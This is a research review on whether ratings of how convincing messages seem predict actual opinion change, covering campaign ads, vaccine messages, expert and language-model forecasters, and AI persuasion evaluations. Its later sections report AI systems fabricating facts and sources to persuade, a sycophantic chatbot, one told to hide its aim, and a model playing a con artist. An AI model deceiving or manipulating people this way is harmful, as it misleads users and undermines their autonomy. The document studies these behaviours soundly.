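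Small differences in points can still be large in proportion. In an earlier thesis, *What's at stake in political messaging?*, Hewitt (2022) concluded that one message may be many times more effective than another with the same goal. The presidential figures are consistent with that. An advertisement two standard deviations above the average would add about 1.5 points, while one two standard deviations below it would add about 0.2. A campaign that reaches millions of voters has good reason to want the stronger advertisement, but an experiment with a few hundred people will often be too small to distinguish either one from advertisements nearer the average.

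An experiment with 500 people per advertisement would pick the better of two presidential advertisements only about 65% of the time. Ratings that had a correlation of 0.45 with the advertisements' true effects would do as well for a fraction of the money. Nobody has shown that ratings of political advertisements are that accurate, but experiments have less of an advantage over ratings when messages barely differ in their effects. Even so, Hewitt and colleagues calculate that campaigns should spend 10% to 13% of their media budgets on testing, because a slightly better advertisement can win many more votes when it is shown widely.

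Health messages may vary more in their effects. Tappin and Hewitt (2024), in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, reviewed experiments that mostly concerned COVID-19 vaccination. Their best guess is that messages have an average effect of 0.10 standard deviations, with a spread 40% as large. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that spread is 1 point. It would be 0.25 points under their pessimistic values and 3 points under their optimistic ones. With 500 people per message and unexplained variation of 15 points, the reliability of the measured effects could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.95.

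### What noise can and cannot explain

The true accuracy behind O'Keefe's 58% could be 65% if the measured effects had a reliability of 0.3. But if the true effects in O'Keefe's pairs typically differed by a fifth of a standard deviation, as in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, even a study with 100 people per message that didn't ask for their views beforehand would have a reliability of about 0.76. The true accuracy would then be only 59%. Defenders who blame noise need to show that the studies were noisy enough to explain the weak link.

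The correction also can't turn a borderline result into a convincing one, because it enlarges the uncertainty along with the estimate. After allowing for some pairs coming from the same study, the interval around the 58% might run from 48% to 68%, which corresponds to observed correlations from −0.06 to 0.54. With a reliability of 0.3, the corrected interval would run from −0.11 to 0.98, so ratings could be anything from slightly misleading to almost perfect.

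Noise also doesn't account well for O'Keefe's other result, the average rank correlation of −0.053. Random error in the effects shrinks a positive correlation but doesn't make it negative on average. Correcting for that error means dividing −0.053 by the square root of the reliability, which leaves it negative, though the −0.053 is an imprecise estimate.

Noise can even make useless ratings seem to predict effectiveness if the same people rate a message and report their attitudes. Suppose every message in a study is equally convincing and equally effective. By chance, some groups will contain more people who already favour the cigarette tax, and those groups will tend to give higher ratings and report more support. If ratings and attitudes correlate at 0.41 across people, the groups' averages will also tend to correlate at about 0.41, and the higher-rated message will seem more effective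 in 63% of pairs. Larger groups make the differences between averages smaller but don't change this correlation.

The attenuation formula doesn't cover studies that use the same people to rate the messages and to measure their effects, because it assumes that errors in the measured effects are unrelated to the ratings. Some studies have done this, so their results could overstate or understate how well ratings predict effects.

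A weak observed link therefore doesn't prove that ratings are useless, at least until we know how reliable the measured effects were. This uncertainty is a good reason to run a better test, but anyone defending ratings still needs evidence that higher-rated messages work better.

### A study large enough to decide

*Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses* (O'Keefe, 2024) argues against using correlations across people to support claims about messages, but this doesn't imply that ratings are a poor substitute for measured effects. A study that compares enough messages could determine whether they are.

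The number of messages matters most. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 at the conventional 5% threshold, a study needs about 123 messages:

number of messages = 3 + (2.80 / 0.255)² ≈ 123

The 2.80 combines the requirements for significance and power, and 0.255 is the correlation after a standard transformation that makes its error easier to calculate. With 500 people per message, the study would need about 61,500 people. Hewitt and colleagues put the cost of testing at $2.50 per person, and Tappin and Hewitt assume $0.75, so recruiting the participants would cost roughly $46,000 to $154,000.

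A separate sample should rate the messages, so that chance differences between groups cannot affect both the ratings and the outcomes. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes a suitable protocol by Kim and Cappella, in which each person rates a random set of messages from a large pool. If each rater judged ten messages, 1,230 raters would provide 100 ratings of every message. The other 61,500 people would each see one randomly chosen message and report their attitudes before and after.

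The messages should all promote the same goal to the same audience. They should also be drafts that a campaign might seriously use, because including hopeless ones would make the messages vary more in quality and probably inflate the correlation.

The figure of 123 messages assumes an observed correlation of 0.25. If 0.25 is instead the true correlation and the measured effects have a reliability of 0.69, the observed correlation will be about 0.21, and the study will need 180 messages and 90,000 people. If the messages' effects vary as little as those of the presidential advertisements did, it will need about 612 messages and 306,000 people. It would be sensible to estimate this variation in a pilot before choosing the study's size.

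Researchers could use fewer participants in total by testing more messages with fewer people each. With 100 people per message and a true spread of 1 point, 406 messages and 40,600 people would be enough to detect a true correlation of 0.25. Each measured effect would be much less reliable, but the larger number of messages would more than make up for it. But researchers would need 406 usable messages, which are easier to produce as short texts than as videos.

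A null result would also be informative. If a study of 123 messages found a correlation of zero, the margin of error would be about 0.18. With a reliability of 0.69, a true pairwise accuracy above about 57% would then be unlikely.

Even this study would only show whether ratings predict effects in a survey. People who scroll past an advertisement on their phones may respond differently from people who are paid to watch it. Tappin and Hewitt's best guess is that messages' true effects in surveys and in real campaigns correlate at 0.5, but they base this on a handful of studies. They propose a "parallel megastudy", which would test the same large set of messages in a survey and in the field at the same time. If a third group of people also rated the messages, researchers could compare how well ratings and survey experiments predict the field results.

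## Can experts or language models tell which message will work?

If ordinary people's ratings are poor at predicting which message will change more minds, message designers could look for better judges. Political campaigns already pay consultants for advice on what to say, and researchers increasingly use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, in place of human participants.

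Researchers often ask experts and language models to predict how much a message will change a particular audience's answers to a particular question, instead of rating how convincing it seems. These forecasts are easier to check than ratings. If an argument raises support for a cigarette tax by 2 points, a forecast of 5 points is 3 points too high, but there is no way to tell whether a rating of 4.2 out of 5 is too high. Forecasters can also consider things other than how convincing the message seems, such as whether most of the audience has already made up its mind.

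Forecasts can be wrong about the size of the effects or about their order. Suppose three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points. Forecasts of 6, 8 and 10 points are far too high but put the messages in the right order. A forecast of 2 points for every message is never wrong by more than 1 point, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

### Political professionals and 172 messages

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested forecasts of how persuasive 172 written messages would be. The messages covered 21 issues, including student debt and border security, and practitioners had already used them all, for example in voter guides and politicians' social media posts. One message, from the Marijuana Policy Project, argued for legalising cannabis by citing a poll in which 66% of Americans supported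 it.

The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people either to read messages on three issues or to read none, then asked their opinions on those issues. They also asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the messages' effects. The practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, and 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

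Practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would work. The public greatly overestimated the messages' effects, while practitioners were more realistic. But once the researchers allowed for that difference, practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Highly experienced practitioners and those who considered themselves experts on an issue did no better.

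On average, fewer than 400 people read each message, so the measured effects were noisy, which lowered everyone's score. That would shrink any advantage practitioners had, but with more than 22,000 practitioner predictions, a large advantage should still have been visible. A more likely explanation for the lack of one is that practitioners rarely learn which of their messages changed minds, because a campaign has used dozens of messages by the time it finds out whether it won.

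### Could a crowd of forecasters do better?

Individual forecasters make different mistakes, and averaging their forecasts cancels some of them out. Whether this would help depends on how much the forecasters agree. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford summarises an interview in which Broockman said that the practitioners disagreed with one another. Stafford takes this as a sign that they lack a shared conventional wisdom, let alone a correct one.

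For averaging, however, disagreement can be an advantage. If each forecast has a correlation of *r* with the true effects, and any two forecasters have a correlation of *c* with each other, then the average of *n* forecasts has this correlation with the true effects:

correlation of the average = *r* × √*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

Averaging practitioners' forecasts can make them more accurate, but only if the forecasts contain some information about the true effects. Broockman and Kalla's team collected about 132 practitioner predictions per message. Suppose each practitioner's forecasts had a correlation of only 0.1 with the true effects, which would let them pick the more persuasive of two messages 53% of the time. The average forecast would be right about 56% of the time if practitioners' forecasts correlated with one another at 0.3, and about 64% of the time if they correlated at 0.05,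 because more of their mistakes would cancel out.

There is good evidence that averaging forecasts makes errors smaller. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) had 208 academic experts forecast how much effort people would put into a task under 15 treatments. The average forecast was quite accurate and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. But the treatments ranged from payment to psychological encouragement, so they probably differed much more than two competent messages do. In the published version, DellaVigna and Pope report that experts as a group did better than non-experts, but not at ranking the treatments.

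### Better guesses about size, but not about order

The same thing happened with forecasts about mask-wearing. *Politicizing mask-wearing* (Dimant, Clemente and colleagues, 2022) asked 1,034 laypeople, academics and behavioural science practitioners to forecast the effects of seven messages that encouraged Americans to wear masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The messages included appeals to patriotic duty, the economy and scientific evidence. Each forecaster made 56 predictions, covering attitudes, intentions, signing a pledge to wear a mask and sharing the pledge, separately for Republicans and Democrats. Accurate predictions earned tickets in a draw for $50 gift cards.

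The experiment, with 4,931 people, found no evidence that any of the messages worked. All three groups of forecasters had expected larger effects, but academics and practitioners made smaller errors than laypeople. With effects measured in standard deviations, laypeople's squared errors were on average 0.29 larger than academics'.

Forecasters can gain that much without knowing anything about the individual messages. Suppose the true effects are all zero, one forecaster predicts 0.1 for every message, and another predicts 0.55 for every message. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.30, a gap of 0.29, even though neither forecaster ranks any message above another. Academics and practitioners may simply have known that short messages rarely accomplish much.

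Dimant and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the average forecasts and the 56 measured effects. But the experiment could hardly have ranked the messages accurately. With roughly 300 people from each party per message, each measured effect had a margin of error of about 0.16 standard deviations, and the true effects were probably much smaller than that. The 56 effects also mixed different outcomes and parties. Forecasters wrongly expected the messages to work much better on Democrats, which would lower the overall correlation even if they had ranked the messages well within each party. Within parties, the correlation was −0.63 for Democrats and 0.30 for Republicans, though the second figure could be due to chance.

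The forecasters were much better at predicting what Republicans and Democrats thought about masks without any of the seven messages than at predicting what would change their views. Their average predictions of attitudes, intentions and pledges in the comparison group correlated at 0.82 with the actual results.

In one comparison in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022), 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies predicted how much each of 53 programmes would increase gym visits. The paper compared their forecasts with those of a "null model", an extreme case of cautious forecasting that predicted no increase for any programme. Such a model can match or beat experts on the size of its errors, as the title indicates, but it is useless for choosing a programme because it makes the same prediction for all of them.

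### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that rates or compares messages in place of people, and it can read thousands of drafts in an afternoon. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (Hoang, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5's persuasiveness ratings correlated closely with people's. That is a good reason to think a model can replace human raters, but if human ratings don't identify the better message, a model that reproduces them won't either. A better test is to compare the models' judgements with whether people changed their minds.

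Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, did this with ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". The researchers paired 3,016 replies that had earned a delta with replies to the same post that had not. They showed each reply separately to eight models and asked them to play the original poster and decide whether the reply had changed their view.

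The models were wrong about 41% to 46% of the time. The researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because exactly half of the replies had earned a delta, kappa is twice the amount by which accuracy exceeds 50%, so GPT-5.5's 0.178 means it was right 58.9% of the time.

These figures also give the models' pairwise accuracy. If a model answers yes for one reply in a pair and no for the other, the yes counts as its choice, and if it gives both the same answer, its choice is random. Scored this way, the models would choose the successful reply in 54% to 59% of pairs. The best would do about as well as the ratings in O'Keefe's review, which were right for 58%.

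The models' task was in some respects harder than the test applied to those ratings. They had to predict how one stranger would react, which is harder than predicting the average reaction of several hundred people. Yes-or-no answers also leave out information, since a model could answer yes for both replies even if it would rate one as more convincing. No human judges attempted the same task, so nobody knows whether people would have done better.

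A delta records that the poster said their view had changed, so it isn't a measured effect either. People are often wrong about whether their views have changed, as Graham and Coppock found with political information. Some replies without a delta may also have helped change the poster's mind later in the discussion.

### What the models get wrong

Chen, Chen and Li compared the features that predicted deltas with those that predicted the models' answers. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. But people were more likely to award a delta to a reply whose vocabulary differed from the original post's, which suggests that they valued new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the post's wording. Confident language also helped with people but made no detectable difference to the models' answers.

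The models also seemed to give too little weight to emotion and too much to credibility. Replies that relied only on emotion changed people's views 42% of the time, but the models accepted 24% of them on average. Replies that combined logic, emotion and an appeal to credibility, such as personal experience or expertise, changed people's views 57% of the time, and the models accepted 66% of them.

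There is little evidence on emotion alone, because only about 1% of the replies, or around 60, relied on it. The 42% therefore has a margin of error of about 12 points. The 57% is much more precise, because about 15% of replies combined all three appeals. But these replies may also have been longer, and it is hard to say how much of their success with the models came from credibility itself.

Some models accepted far too many replies and others far too few. This is less of a problem for a designer than it looks, because a model with the same bias towards every message can still rank them correctly. The wording of the task also had a large effect. When the researchers asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, instead of giving a personal reaction, all eight accepted fewer replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's wrong acceptances fell from 38% of its judgements to 9%,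 while its wrong rejections rose from 8% to 38%. Its total error rate barely changed, so the new wording mainly made it accept fewer replies.

Using several models as a panel may not help much. The models agreed with one another more than with the people who had awarded the deltas, with kappas between 0.19 and 0.55. This suggests that they share many mistakes, which a panel would not cancel out.

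Hoang and colleagues used data from the same forum but showed models both replies at once and asked which was more persuasive. Three older models were right for 57%, 62% and 65% of pairs. The researchers then had the models rate each reply on eight qualities, such as how influential, interesting or shareable it was, and trained a conventional classifier to predict deltas from the ratings. Its accuracy was between 73% and 83%, depending on which model supplied the ratings.

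If those figures hold up, models detect useful features of a message but combine them badly into a verdict, and a designer with records of past successes could correct for this. However, the paper describes the replies given to the models for rating as "one labeled positive, one negative". If the models' input included those labels, it showed which reply had won, which would inflate the classifier's accuracy.

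### Language models as forecasters

Models look much better in studies where they predict the results of experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary participants, plus the text and questions from each experiment, and had it simulate the participants' answers. GPT-4's forecast of a treatment's effect was the difference between the average simulated answers in two groups. Across 476 effects, the forecasts correlated at 0.85 with the real results.

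The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and nearly 120,000 participants. It reports that GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the real effects stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when its training data ended, so it wasn't just reproducing results from that data. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, and that combining its forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

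Doubling every effect does not change their order, so this error would not mislead a designer who only wants to pick the best draft. If predicted and real effects follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.85 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 82%. But that accuracy is for two effects picked at random from the collection, and the two may come from experiments on unrelated subjects.

A model could achieve a correlation of 0.85 without being able to rank messages within the same experiment. Suppose the average effects of different experiments have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the effects of messages within each experiment have a standard deviation of 3 points around that average. If a model predicts every experiment's average perfectly but gives all the messages in it the same forecast, its forecasts will have a correlation of 0.86 with the real effects. It would still do no better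 than chance at picking the more effective of two messages from the same experiment.

The published study also includes a better test, which uses 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments for the same goal. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with these effects than with those in the main collection, though about as strongly as the pooled predictions of experts. This suggests that some of its success in the main collection came from predicting which kinds of experiment produce large effects.

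### A realistic audience is not enough

Simulated participants can resemble real ones and still give bad forecasts of an intervention's effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used three small language models to simulate 59,508 participants in a test of 11 climate interventions in 62 countries. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, almost the same as simple regressions fitted to human data. But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

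Making the simulated people more realistic often made the forecasts worse. When Li and Ji gave the models examples of answers from similar real participants, individual answers became more accurate overall, but errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Asking the models to reason through a psychological theory of environmental behaviour reduced those errors in eight of the nine, although it didn't consistently improve individual answers. A company that shows its simulated voters match an opinion poll has therefore not shown that they can predict which advertisement will work best.

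Behaviour was especially hard to predict. Belief in climate change correlated with environmental action at only 0.11 among real participants, compared with 0.39 in one model's basic simulation. The models seem to overestimate how often people who agree with a message will also act on it. Li and Ji also rewrote a message about the scientific consensus to reverse its argument. The predicted effect on belief fell by 4.5 points, as it should have, but the predicted effect on action fell by only 1.3 points. When they removed the argument's force without reversing it, the predicted effect on action rose by 3.5 points.

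### Why similar messages are harder to rank

Predicting whether a message works at all can be very easy. The presidential advertisements that Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analysed raised support by 0.85 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.34 between advertisements. If the effects follow a bell curve, more than 99% of the advertisements helped their candidate, so someone who had never watched them could predict that each one worked and almost always be right. But two randomly chosen advertisements would typically differ by only about 0.4 points, and knowing how well advertisements work in general doesn't help to predict which of the two is better.

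A high accuracy figure can mean very little until we know how well a simple rule, such as always predicting that an experiment will find the expected effect, would do. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature, with 78% accuracy. If, say, 70% of those experiments had found the effect their designers expected, the simple rule would have been 70% accurate. The models did worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, where the obvious prediction may be less reliable.

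General knowledge helps a forecaster predict that people will change their minds more easily about an unfamiliar policy than about abortion, or that payment will motivate people more than a slogan. When two drafts have the same goal, audience and format, most of that knowledge applies equally to both, so the forecaster has to predict how readers will react to a particular example or turn of phrase, which is what the political practitioners failed to do.

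To test whether a model can help choose messages, a designer could give it pairs of messages from past experiments, each pair from the same experiment, and count how often it picks the more effective one. The experiments should be ones that cannot have been in the model's training data. The designer could also ask human raters to judge the same pairs, since a model that is right 60% of the time is worth using if the raters are right 55% of the time, but not if they are right 65% of the time.

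## AI persuasion studies that use ratings and those that measure change

Researchers and AI companies have tried to find out how persuasive messages written by language models are. Some collect ratings, while others measure changes in opinion. Both methods have led to claims that AI is about as persuasive as people, but ratings alone can only show that people find AI text about as convincing as human text.

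### What the "80th to 90th percentile" means

OpenAI built a persuasion test from ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view. OpenAI (2024) describes the test in the system card for its o1 model, a report on the model's safety testing:

1. OpenAI collected posts from the forum, such as one arguing that guests should take off their shoes by default.
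2. It collected persuasive replies by human users as a baseline.
3. It had models write their own replies to the posts.
4. Human graders read a post and a reply by either a person or a model, then scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5.
5. From 3,000 such evaluations, OpenAI calculated the probability that a randomly chosen model reply scored higher than a randomly chosen human reply.

That probability was about 80% to 90% for o1 and the other models in the test. OpenAI described this as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans. OpenAI (2025) reported the same range for o3-mini.

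The percentile can be misleading because it is an average across a model's replies. A model would reach the 85th percentile if each of its replies outscored 85% of the human replies, but also if half of its replies outscored all the human ones and the other half outscored only 70%. The figure also compares replies, not people, so it doesn't mean that o1 is more persuasive than 80% of people.

The 80% to 90% figure also doesn't measure how much anyone's opinion changed. If the scores of model and human replies follow bell curves with the same spread, it means that the models' average score was 1.2 to 1.8 standard deviations higher. That gap is very large for ratings and would be extraordinary for attitude change. Suppose human replies raise support for a policy by 3 points on average and model replies raise it by 4, with a standard deviation of 15 points in individual readers' changes. The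 model is then a third more persuasive, but a random reader of a model reply will move further than a random reader of a human reply only 52% of the time. To reach 80%, the model would need an advantage of about 18 points.

The graders also weren't the people the replies were meant to persuade. No original poster read the models' replies, so they couldn't earn a delta. The human replies in the baseline probably had earned one, since OpenAI chose them for being persuasive. The graders therefore seem to have preferred untested replies to ones that had changed someone's mind. The models may have argued better, but graders may also reward polish and thoroughness, which might matter less to someone who holds the opposite view. OpenAI could have checked this by including human replies that had failed to earn a delta. If graders couldn't tell those from the successful ones, their preference for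 the models' replies would be weak evidence that the models change more minds.

OpenAI used these scores in deciding whether to release models. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, allowed release only if the company rated a model's risk "medium" or lower after safety measures. OpenAI rated both o1 and o3-mini medium for persuasion and described their arguments as "similarly persuasive" to human writing. Equally persuasive replies would have scored about 50%, so that description understates the graders' preference. OpenAI reserved the term "superhuman" for scores above the 95th percentile.

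In another of OpenAI's tests, people compared short political posts by two models and chose the more persuasive one. OpenAI's o1 won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o in the December 2024 system card and 53.3% in the January 2025 one, perhaps because OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in between. Two further tests measured the behaviour of GPT-4o rather than of people. In one, a model played a con artist and tried to get GPT-4o to hand over some of an imaginary $100. A version of o3-mini without the usual safety training got a payment in 79% of conversations, but only 9% of the money.

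In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories the framework tracks. The percentiles are therefore mainly of historical interest, but they show how a company can come to rely on perceived effectiveness when it wants to know actual effectiveness.

### When raters preferred GPT-3 to official messages

An earlier study, *Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023), collected ratings and attitudes from the same people. It compared the CDC's messages about COVID-19 vaccines with messages by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Even when the prompt included examples of good messages, only 16 of GPT-3's 52 attempts were usable without editing. The researchers took ten CDC messages from the agency's website and social media, and picked ten GPT-3 messages to represent the model's best work, so the study compared the CDC with GPT-3 assisted by a human editor.

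Each of 852 people read one message without being told who had written it. They rated its effectiveness and the strength of its argument, then reported their attitude to vaccination. The GPT-3 messages did better on all three measures, but the differences in ratings were small. On a five-point scale, vaccinated people rated the effectiveness of GPT-3's messages 3.77 and the CDC's 3.73, while unvaccinated people rated them 2.98 and 2.73. Vaccinated people's ratings were 0.8 to 1 point higher than unvaccinated people's, a much larger gap than the one between GPT-3 and the CDC.

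The attitude scores are better evidence than the ratings. On a scale from −4 to 4, unvaccinated people averaged 0.50 after reading a GPT-3 message and −0.39 after reading a CDC message. Participants were randomly assigned to messages, so the difference suggests that GPT-3's messages left them with more favourable attitudes than the CDC's did. The gap was about 0.35 standard deviations, compared with about 0.22 for perceived effectiveness, so someone relying on the ratings would have picked the more persuasive source but underestimated its advantage.

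Participants did not report their attitudes before reading, and every group read a vaccine message. GPT-3's messages may have improved attitudes, or the CDC's may have worsened them. The study supports the claim that the selected GPT-3 messages worked better than the CDC's, but not that they persuaded anyone.

Other researchers have drawn conclusions about effectiveness from ratings alone. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, AI-generated advertisements scored slightly higher than health agencies' advertisements on four of five measures of perceived effectiveness. The researchers conclude that such advertisements can "match or exceed the effectiveness" of traditional ones. The ratings support this conclusion only if advertisements with higher ratings are also more effective, which is disputed.

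### Asking for people's opinions before and after

Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness* (2024) measured how much arguments changed people's support for a claim. Participants reported their support for a claim, such as that governments should regulate emotional AI companions, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then read an argument of about 250 words for the claim and reported their support again. An argument's score was the average increase in support.

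The study covered 56 claims on 28 topics, mostly topics on which few people have firm views. Three people wrote an argument for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer, and five Claude models wrote arguments using four prompts. Within each class of model, newer generations changed opinions more. The most capable model, Claude 3 Opus, did slightly worse than the human writers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the prompt that allowed the models to make up facts and sources produced the most persuasive arguments.

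Participants in Anthropic's study rated how much they supported the claims. They did not rate the arguments, although Anthropic describes the newer models' arguments as "rated to be more persuasive", which makes this sound like a study of perceived effectiveness.

The weakest part of the design is the control condition, in which participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their opinions hardly changed, which shows that careless answers did not produce large shifts. But this condition can't measure how much support for a debatable claim would have risen anyway, for example because participants guessed that the researchers wanted it to. Few people would change their answer about an indisputable fact for that reason. A better control group would answer the same questions about emotional AI companions twice and read something irrelevant in between.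 In experiments with 76,977 people, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the opinions of people who had a persuasive conversation with those of a control group that didn't.

If all the arguments make readers equally inclined to please the researchers, the comparison between models and human writers is still fair. Comparing individual arguments is harder, because only three people read each one. If readers' changes have a standard deviation of 1 point and the arguments' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the average of three readers has a standard error of 0.58 points, and the scores have a reliability of about 0.21. Even ratings that ranked the arguments perfectly by true effect would agree with the scores on only about 65% of pairs. Anthropic published all the arguments and scores, and anyone who uses them to test human raters or LLM judges has to allow for this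 noise.

### Policy messages and a test of human choice

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Participants reported their support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. The control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing.

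Bai and colleagues did not accept earlier research on how persuasive people found AI text as proof that it persuades. They argue that favourable views of a message often accompany attitude change, but that making people view a message more favourably doesn't necessarily change their attitudes. They also point out that the main worry about AI in politics is that campaigns will use it to shift opinions, so a study should measure opinions.

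Two of the experiments included messages written by ordinary people. In the smoking study, these writers competed for a $100 bonus. The table shows how many points each kind of message added to support, compared with the control group.

| | Smoking ban | Assault weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| Message by a model | 3.62 | 1.81 |
| Message by a person | 3.36 | 2.35 |
| Message by a model, chosen by a person from five | 5.04 | 2.35 |

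The third experiment covered four other policies, including a carbon tax, and the models' messages raised support by 3.15 points. This is good evidence that AI text changed opinions, at least for a few minutes. The comparison with human writers is less precise. On the smoking ban, the models' advantage was 0.26 points, with a 95% interval from −1.60 to 2.12. Since the human messages raised support by 3.36 points, the models could have been anywhere from little more than half as persuasive as people to over 60% more persuasive.

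Readers also described each message's author, usually without suspecting that any of them was a machine. They rated the models as better informed and more logical than the human authors, by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. Anyone who relied on those ratings would have expected the models' messages to be more persuasive. But readers found the human authors more original and more inclined to tell stories, so ratings of those traits would have favoured the human messages.

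The last row of the table reports a direct test of whether people can pick a more persuasive message. In the smoking study, 300 people each read five of the models' messages and chose the one they thought most likely to persuade. Other participants then read the chosen messages. Across both experiments, the chosen messages raised support by 0.94 points more than randomly selected ones, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.88.

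This design avoids the main problems with correlations across people, because one group judged the messages and another reported their attitudes. How good the choices were depends on how much the messages' true effects differed. The best of five messages will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 2 points, perfect choices would have gained 2.3 points, and a gain of 0.94 points would imply a correlation of about 0.4 between perceived and actual effectiveness. The interval is consistent with correlations from zero to about 0.8, so the result gives some support to the use of ratings but is far from conclusive.

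### Do AI labels lower ratings but not persuasion?

Researchers can compare the two measures by labeling the same text as written by AI for some readers but not others. Many people distrust AI, so they might rate a message lower if they learn that a model wrote it. If it still changed their minds just as much, ratings would be a poor predictor of the label's effect on persuasion.

Karinshak and colleagues seem to have found that labelling a message as AI-written can lower its ratings without changing its effect on attitudes. In a further experiment, 1,496 people read the same GPT-3 and CDC messages, either with no label or with a label, sometimes false, naming AI, the CDC or doctors as the source. Messages with an AI label got lower ratings than messages with none, but the researchers reported that attitudes to vaccination were "similar across all conditions". The averages are less clear-cut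 than that description suggests.

| | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 messages: perceived effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| GPT-3 messages: attitude to vaccination (−4 to 4) | 2.80 | 2.38 |
| CDC messages: perceived effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.45 |
| CDC messages: attitude to vaccination (−4 to 4) | 2.29 | 2.49 |

With the AI label, ratings of GPT-3's messages were lower and attitudes towards vaccination were less favourable. For the CDC's messages, both were slightly higher with the label. The drop in attitudes for GPT-3's messages was 0.42 points, with a margin of error of about 0.44, so it narrowly missed statistical significance. That doesn't show that the label had no effect on attitudes.

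A larger experiment has a similar weakness. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some people saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI, which had no detectable effect on any measure. Others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and some of these warnings also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

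The explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence. However, people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, depending on the warning, which is almost as much as the 0.11 fall in perceived objectivity. Only the fall in objectivity was statistically significant. The results for willingness to repair the relationship support that conclusion better, because the longer warning had an estimated effect of −0.01 and the interval rules out an improvement of more than 0.09.

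*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of UK adults, which is better than the usual online volunteers. According to its full title, labelling an article as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy but had "limited broader effects". This fits the idea that labels affect judgements of a text more than what people take from it. To show that a label affects ratings and persuasion differently, researchers need to express both effects in standard deviations and test the difference between them. It isn't enough for one effect to be significant and the other not.

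In other experiments, the two measures agree. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message on one of four policies from Anthropic's dataset. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points. The AI label changed that rise by 0.11 points compared with no label, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so it probably reduced the effect by less than a fifth. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate readers thought the message was.

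The label in that experiment gave readers new information, since only 31% of those without one thought that AI had written the message. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults chatted, with or without a label, with a model that argued for a policy. The label added very little information here, because at least 98% of every group knew that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one. The label also had practically no effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

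A third group in that experiment also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They also rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale than people who saw only the AI label did, and found the conversation more manipulative. Ratings and attitude change fell together when the disclosure gave people a reason to be wary. Some of the fall in attitude change may be underreporting, though, because people who know that a chatbot was instructed to persuade them may not like to admit that it succeeded.

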